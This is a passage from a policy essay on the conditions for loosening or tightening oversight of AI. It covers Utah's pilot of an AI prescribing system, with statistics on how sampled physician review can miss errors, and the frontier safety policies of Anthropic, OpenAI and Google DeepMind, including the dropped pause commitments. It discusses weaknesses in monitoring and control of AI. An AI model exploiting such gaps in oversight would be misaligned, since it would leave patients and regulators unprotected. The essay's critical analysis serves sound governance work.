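| 3% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

Even this overstates what the first stage can show about the AI. A physician approves each of those prescriptions, so a clean record is evidence that the AI and the physician are safe together. Better evidence about the AI alone is how often the physician had to overrule it and how serious the AI's mistakes would have been. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. But a system with a true agreement rate of only 93% would have a 29% chance of reaching 95% in a sample of 100.

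The hard stops are more difficult to test, because few patients will trigger them. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one, a system that misses a quarter of such cases has a 6% chance of catching all ten. Testers can add cases by feeding the system invented patients who are pregnant or under 18. Utah says outside auditors will stress-test the safeguards, which could supply the extra cases.

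The people judging the pilot are only partly independent of Nolla. State officials must approve the benchmarks, and they check the key figures that companies report. But Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, and a physician who works for the company may find it easier to agree with its product. Nolla does face some legal risk, because its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids it to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

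### What should tighten oversight again

A rule that can only loosen restrictions relies on the early results continuing to hold. Utah asks every company applying for a medical pilot to explain how it would return to an earlier stage if performance fell or patients were harmed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. A severe adverse event or critical system failure automatically requires the company to report it within 24 hours, stop the AI from prescribing on its own, and return to having physicians review everything.

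This is a good trigger for harm that somebody notices. But as oversight loosens, physicians see fewer of the mistakes that should lead to tightening it. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them wrong, and physicians check a random tenth. There is a 35% chance that they see none of the mistakes. In May, the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), citing medical researchers, complained to the state that pilots like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

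A falling agreement rate could therefore be a second trigger. For example, physicians might check 50 prescriptions a week and return to full review if they disagreed with seven or more. If the true agreement rate stayed at 95%, this would cause a false alarm about every year and a half. If the rate fell to 85%, the chance of returning to full review would be 64% each week and about 95% within three weeks.

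The pilot should also return to the first stage after a substantial change to the AI model, because the earlier patients were treated using a different system. Shuttle engineers had the same reason to retest their software after a change.

Utah has already had to revise one of these rules. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested in a letter that nobody had consulted it, and recommended suspending the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state did not suspend the pilot, and after about three months of use it had reported no serious safety incidents. The board now has a working group that discusses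 new proposals with the AI office.

The state has since made Doctronic's condition stricter. At first the company could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 before it can advance. If there were ten equal groups, the old rule would have let each advance after about 25 prescriptions, which is enough to rule out only harm rates above about 11%. The new rule lowers that threshold to 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs from the list. Officials can therefore change a condition after a pilot has started without weakening it, especially when people who don't profit from the pilot press them.

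### What AI companies promise at the threshold

Anthropic published the first version of its safety conditions in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause. The policy therefore had a trigger and a cautious default, though Anthropic judged its own compliance and could rewrite the policy.

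One trigger for a pause was AI's ability to speed up AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy with a version that no longer promised to pause. According to Firstpost, it told reporters that it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

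Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains more fully that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could just as easily have made it in 2023, when the promise required little of the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised Anthropic for changing the policy openly instead of quietly breaking it. He also thought the company had in effect given up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable.

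Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on its rivals. The policy applies these promises to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no rival will soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
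| Every rival that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close behind and careless | No specific promise to delay |

The policy does not list the last situation, and its other promises do not cover it. This situation also worries most people who fear a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in unlisted cases, which leaves the option open but does not oblige it to pause.

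The threshold has been hard to define. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress in a way likely to cause further acceleration. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

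In July 2026 Anthropic ruled out a broader reading. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at the usual ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Under the revised wording this doesn't count, because the overall pace has not risen and may continue as before. The revision fairly describes what would cause runaway progress, but it also makes the condition less likely to be met when AI systems are already doing much of the research.

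METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, then questioned Anthropic's reading of its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published this, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, though a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not. Anthropic based its conclusion on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what current models had done, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

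Anthropic was therefore willing to announce that it had crossed its own line, which counts against the suspicion that it would keep moving the line to avoid such an announcement. But under the February rewrite, crossing the line no longer triggers an automatic pause. It commits the company to stronger security projects, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and reports that outsiders review. Those reviewers can publish their disagreement, as METR did, but they can't stop a model. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether to go ahead. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too.

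Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. This shows that a company can hold back when its rules don't clearly require it to, but it also leaves the company free to decide when to end the pause.

The other two leading developers also leave themselves room to relax their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development too. If an AI system could fully automate AI research, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the danger had actually changed,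 announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, the case for its safety must be reviewed before the model is launched externally and, for some levels concerning AI research, before it is used on a large scale inside the company. Under the February 2025 version, Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have thus treated their rivals' behaviour as a possible reason to do less.

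Smaller promises have been easier to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished on 6 October 2026. The goal was measurable, but Anthropic chose the test and marked it, and the policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments".

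### Public commitments, with and without dates

Governments could supply the outside judge and the default that company promises lack. Their commitments in 2026 varied widely in how much they required.

| | Who must act | When | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six AI and chip companies | Auditors by 31 December 2026; standards due by 31 January 2027 | They break a voluntary promise |
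| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | No dates | They break a vague voluntary promise |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Developers and users of such systems | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Regulators can fine them |

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Anyone will be able to check whether they have. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so at first the auditors may have no common standard to apply. An auditor that the company chooses and pays is also less independent than a city's lift inspector. The published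 deadlines cover who does the checking, but they don't settle what a company must do with a model that fails.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026) has different supporters, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still help other developers look for the same fault in their own systems. But a signatory could refuse outside testing by saying it was not appropriate, and nobody could prove otherwise.

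The European Union's AI Act is a law, with fines for companies that break it. It puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants or run medical devices. Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them by 16 months (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It delayed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028.

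The deadline was delayed mainly because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready, and without them it would have been hard to comply. But companies that had prepared early gained little from doing so, and others may now expect the next deadline to move too. Lawmakers could have written a default for this case, such as simpler duties that would apply until the standards were ready.

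The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect on schedule in December 2026. Officials can recognise such an app without years of work on standards, which makes it much easier to regulate than a "high-risk" system.

### The case against fixed conditions

People who write a rule before a technology exists may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's first policy, for example, treated an early ability of AI systems to copy themselves and adapt as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for them. The policy also required Anthropic to test models every three months, which it found left teams too little time to improve the tests. When it finished one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months. It has since replaced its lists of future safeguards,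 which it found too rigid, with a requirement for a strong argument for safety.

These are good reasons to revise a rule, but not to leave the revision entirely to the company that has to obey it. It would be better if an outside body approved changes and the old condition stayed in force until a replacement was ready. The company could also apply a weaker condition only to models it had not yet begun to train, so that it could correct a mistake without excusing a model that was about to fail the test. Strong arguments are more flexible than lists, but someone other than whoever makes them needs the power to reject them.

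A cautious default can also harm people. If Utah made Nolla treat 3,000 patients safely each time before it loosened the rules, people far from a dermatologist would wait longer for treatment. Utah instead demands more evidence when a mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo. On that principle, 100 supervised patients may be a reasonable start for an acne cream, while a system that could help someone make a biological weapon would need much stronger evidence before release.

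The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may not pause when one developer does. Suppose a careful developer's work carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 3%, for a total of about 4%. If the careful developer stops and the rival carries on as before, the risk falls to 3%. But if the rival takes over the careful developer's customers and researchers and speeds up, its risk could rise to 5%, and the pause would have made everybody less safe. Nobody knows which would happen, and a company that would lose money by pausing has an incentive to believe the second.

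Anthropic's answer is to ask governments to bind everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He proposes principles for legislation on that basis. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Lawmakers could draw on that framework, but they would still have to pass a law, and Anthropic can't set a deadline for them to do so.

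Until they do, companies can make promises that depend on one another. But three companies might each agree to stop once they had strong evidence that the other two would, and all three could then wait forever. In the example of the ten organisations, knowing how many others had committed helped each one. An inspector with access to all three companies could provide that knowledge by announcing when each had met the same condition. The auditors due under the Accord could eventually do this, if the standards are the same for every company and the auditors are free to publish their findings.
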